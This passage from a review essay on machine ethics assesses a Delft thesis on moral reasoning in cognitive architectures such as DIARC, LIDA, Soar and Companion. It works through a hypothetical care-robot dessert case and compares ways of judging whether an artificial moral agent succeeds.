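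Most of these agents can take in new facts, but only Companion learns norms from people. People can't teach the others bad norms, but if a hospital revised its privacy policy, a programmer would have to update those agents.

### The Delft review

Hajdas examined nine implementations to see how well cognitive architectures are suited to implementing moral reasoning. Three of them model people, using CLARION, eBICA and MONE. The other six are the systems in the table apart from Companion. In MONE, the Moral Neural Engine, a simulated agent can eat someone else's apple, and learns from the consequences to leave it alone. MONE is the only one of the nine whose moral framework changed with experience.

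No two of the studies used the same architecture, and none used a standard benchmark. Four of the six studies of moral agents (on DIARC, LIDA, Soar and ARCADIA) describe no formal validation. At most they state what the agent has to do for a run to count as a success. The three modelling studies had a firmer basis for comparison in human data or findings from neuroscience. In all nine studies, the researchers chose a moral behaviour or question first, then an architecture they thought would suit it. None set out to find how well an architecture handles morality, so they would not have answered Hajdas's question even if all nine had fully succeeded.

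He concludes that architectures are "conditionally suitable". People can observe the agents' reasoning in small experiments, but nobody has shown that the agents can handle realistic ones, and many do no better than existing solutions that don't use an architecture. He suggests that architectures are hard to learn, which may be why so many researchers settle for simple prohibitions. However, his definition of suitability includes the researchers' attitudes to their own results. These were positive throughout, but they are weak evidence because people usually have hopes for a system they have built.

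The review is a bachelor's thesis by a single reviewer who had ten weeks to complete it. He excluded papers not written in English and systems that use neural networks, although it is not obvious why the second rule did not exclude MONE, which imitates structures in the brain. His search terms included the general phrase "cognitive architecture" but named only ACT-R, Soar and LIDA, so he could easily have missed work on other architectures. He used a language model to find relevant passages and checked its quotations by hand, but he did not verify the studies' claims.

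He also makes some small mistakes. He gives 64 participants for the InfoRob study instead of the 63 reported in the paper. He describes the DIARC robot as enforcing social distancing, but Jackson and colleagues never gave it that job and mention the pandemic only to explain why they replayed recorded data. Anyone who relies on his tables should check them against the original papers.

The finding about reuse is correct for the nine papers but too strong for the field as a whole. Groups at Tufts and the Colorado School of Mines have both built moral mechanisms for DIARC, and the group behind the Soar robot has published at least three papers on ethical agents in Soar. But no group has taken another group's norms and tests, run them again and improved on the result.

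*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), an older and larger survey, checked its classifications more thoroughly. It covered 48 systems of all kinds, not just those with cognitive architectures. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each system by ethical theory, but still disagreed on four papers after several rounds. The team then sent its classifications to 45 of the systems' authors. Eighteen replied, twelve of them with mostly minor corrections or extra citations, and the team changed six entries. Since three assessors could not always agree on which theory a system implements, one reviewer's labels are provisional, including Hajdas's description of the Soar robot as utilitarian.

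### What the architecture does and what the rules do

In all seven systems, a designer could reverse the agent's moral conduct by changing the hand-written content and keeping the same architecture. For example, the washroom norm is one line in the DIARC planner's input, and without that line the robot would plan to take the picture. Since this would be true of any general mechanism, it is more useful to compare what each architecture adds to the content it receives.

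DIARC's planner adds quite a lot. It extended the ban on pictures to a command to report who was in the washroom, even though nobody had written a rule against such reports. The planner is a separate program, though, and could presumably do this for another robot. DIARC itself supplies the planner's input and keeps that input up to date.

Companion also draws conclusions that nobody wrote down, such as that shoving a patient is wrong because it harms someone. Cogent can find a combination of propositions that its programmer didn't list, but the link weights determine which one. In CareBot, the competition for the broadcast puts emergencies before meals, but only because a designer made the emergency signal strong enough.

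In the other three systems, the moral behaviour is mostly hand-written. Soar resolves the preferences among the home robot's options, but ranking three foods does not require a cognitive architecture, and Hajdas does not describe the robot using Soar's more distinctive ability to reason about an impasse. ACT-R retrieves facts for InfoRob's conversation, but InfoRob's open-mindedness is a single conditional. ARCADIA selects a focus on every cycle, but its programmers specified that the yellow key conflicts with the green one.

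An architecture contributes most when it applies a norm to situations the norm does not mention. Researchers could measure this by counting how many different situations an agent handles correctly for each norm they wrote, a count that is one for the agent with the keys.

### One dessert, four mechanisms

Madl and Franklin never ran their dessert case, and nobody has tested it on several architectures. The comparison below is an illustration, worked out by hand from the published mechanisms with invented moral content. A diabetic patient asks a robot for a very sweet dessert, and no caregiver answers the robot's call. The robot has information about the patient's diabetes and the dessert's sugar content.

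| Mechanism | Content supplied by hand | He asks once | He repeats the request three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDA's proposers and objectors | An objection that mentions diabetes | Holds the dessert back | Serves it |
| DIARC's planner | A ban on serving sugary food to diabetics | Refuses | Refuses each time |
| Soar with scores | Dessert −3, fruit 1, refusal −2 | Offers fruit | Offers fruit each time |
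| Companion's axioms | Facts linking sugar to harm, and withholding to lack of access | Finds both serving and withholding impermissible | The same |

The LIDA robot gives in because its timer gets shorter with each repetition. With the numbers from the example about copying software, the timer runs out on the third repetition before the objection can come back.

The DIARC robot refuses the patient's request for dessert however often he repeats it. It does not offer fruit instead, because its goal specifies the dessert and the planner looks only for ways to reach that goal. If the designers also required the robot to give patients whatever they request, it could not make any plan.

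Soar's scores are those from the earlier ice cream example. They make the robot the most accommodating of the four, but repeated requests don't change its decision because they change neither the patient's pleasure nor his health. Companion reaches no decision because its axioms about harm and access to resources conflict here. The robot would detect a dilemma and need another way to resolve it.

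Some of these differences come from the content. The DIARC robot, for example, would comply if nobody had written the ban.

Other differences come from the mechanisms and appear when the situation changes slightly. Suppose the kitchen makes the dessert with a quarter of the sugar, which reduces the health effect from −8 to −2. In Soar, the dessert's score rises to 5 − 2 = 3, which is higher than the fruit's, so the robot serves the dessert. The DIARC robot refuses if the new version still counts as "sugary" and complies if it doesn't, so its answer depends on the threshold its designers chose.

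With the content in the table, none of the four robots would serve the dessert when he first asks, even if his blood sugar were dangerously low. The norm, the objection, the scores and the fact about harm all refer to diabetes, but none includes an exception for low blood sugar. Designers could add one to any of the four robots, but none of the architectures provides the medical knowledge it requires.

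Hajdas recommends studies that test different architectures on identical moral tasks. To learn anything about the architectures, researchers would also have to give every agent the same facts and norms, which is difficult when one system represents a norm as a score and another as a prohibition. They could then keep the architecture fixed, change the norms, and see whether changing the norms or changing the architecture affected the results more.

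### What could count as success

Ranking the four responses to the dessert request requires a standard. Most systems in the table were tested for conformity, meaning the agent succeeds if its conduct meets norms that someone has specified. Van Dang and colleagues, for example, call their robot's decisions ethically valid and report that it complied with both the original and the modified laws.

An agent can conform perfectly to a bad or incomplete standard, as the DIARC robot does when it refuses sugar to a patient who is about to faint. A defender can reply that conformity is still the right test, because engineers cannot tell what a norm leads to until the agent follows it reliably. People other than the builders can also write the norms and test cases, which would answer much of the objection. Schellinck and Esfandiari propose creating moral agents through cognitive modelling and test-driven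 development, which would at least require engineers to write the tests before the program. Of the systems in the table, Companion comes closest to having independent tests, although its builders chose some of the labels.

The InfoRob study relied on a different standard, users' approval. But people may approve of a robot because it gives them what they want. The diabetic patient would probably give the highest rating to the robot that served the dessert. This objection is weaker when the choice mainly affects the user's own life. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses the suggestion that care robots should be moral avatars of their users, to enhance the users' autonomy in a substantial sense. Even then, the values the patient holds on reflection may differ from what he wants in the moment, so a single rating straight after the dessert would be a poor measure of whether the robot had respected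 his autonomy.

The robot's actions may also affect other people in the home. A Robohub article about a competition for household robots proposes judging an ethical design by questions such as how likely the situation is in a real home, how well the solution limits physical and psychological harm, whether it is fair to everyone involved, and whether it breaks any of the household's unspoken rules. These questions cover more than a satisfaction score does, but judges would still have to decide how to rate a solution that did well on one and badly on another.

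Designers can instead rely on ethicists' judgments. In *Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) advocate an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if a significant number of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. Their program learns principles from cases that have an agreed answer. In one case, a patient refuses medicine. Notifying an overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse, so notifying scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on respecting autonomy. The program learned to prefer notifying whenever notifying scores at least 1 higher on preventing harm.

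A match with an ethicist's answers shows that the machine can predict what ethicists will say, which makes it a descriptive model of the judgments of a small profession. Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that it would be unwise to let machines operate in a domain where no consensus emerges. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. If the ethicists disagree about the dessert and the robot therefore does nothing, the patient goes without dessert, just as if the ethicists had all agreed to refuse it.

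A recent study shows that ethicists' evaluations depend heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot whose user keeps acknowledging reminders but does not take his medicine. The robot can remind him again, record the missed dose or alert a care worker. The researchers gave the robot four "characters", with different priorities for autonomy and wellbeing and different tolerance for risk, and tested each in six cases. Two ethicists then rated the robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable).

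The two ethicists' average scores were 4.25 and 4.0. They gave the same score in 12 of the 24 runs and differed by two points in 2 runs. In one case, all four versions of the robot behaved identically and alerted the care worker, but the second ethicist's scores ranged from 3 to 5. This ethicist had expected the two versions with the strongest preference for autonomy to respect it more, even against expert opinion. The instructions had asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character, so the scores partly measure whether the robot acted in character, not only how it treated the user.

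In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test that does not depend on experts. As Madl and Franklin describe it, an observer compares a machine's behaviour with that of humans without knowing which is which. The machine passes if, on average, the observer does not judge it less moral than the humans. In 2015, Madl and Franklin knew of no artificial moral agent that came close to passing a full version. A current language model would probably do much better if the observer only read its answers, but a full test for a care robot would also have to cover what the robot did on the ward.

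The test doesn't require agreement on an ethical theory, but average human conduct is a low standard for a machine that looks after sick people. If the staff on a ward were often impatient with confused patients, an equally impatient robot could pass. One reply is that the machine is free to do better than people. Unusual ability could give a machine away in Turing's original test, but it would not count against one here. The organisers could also raise the standard by comparing the robot with the best nurses on the ward, but they would then have to decide who the best nurses are, which requires the kind of moral standard the test was meant to avoid.
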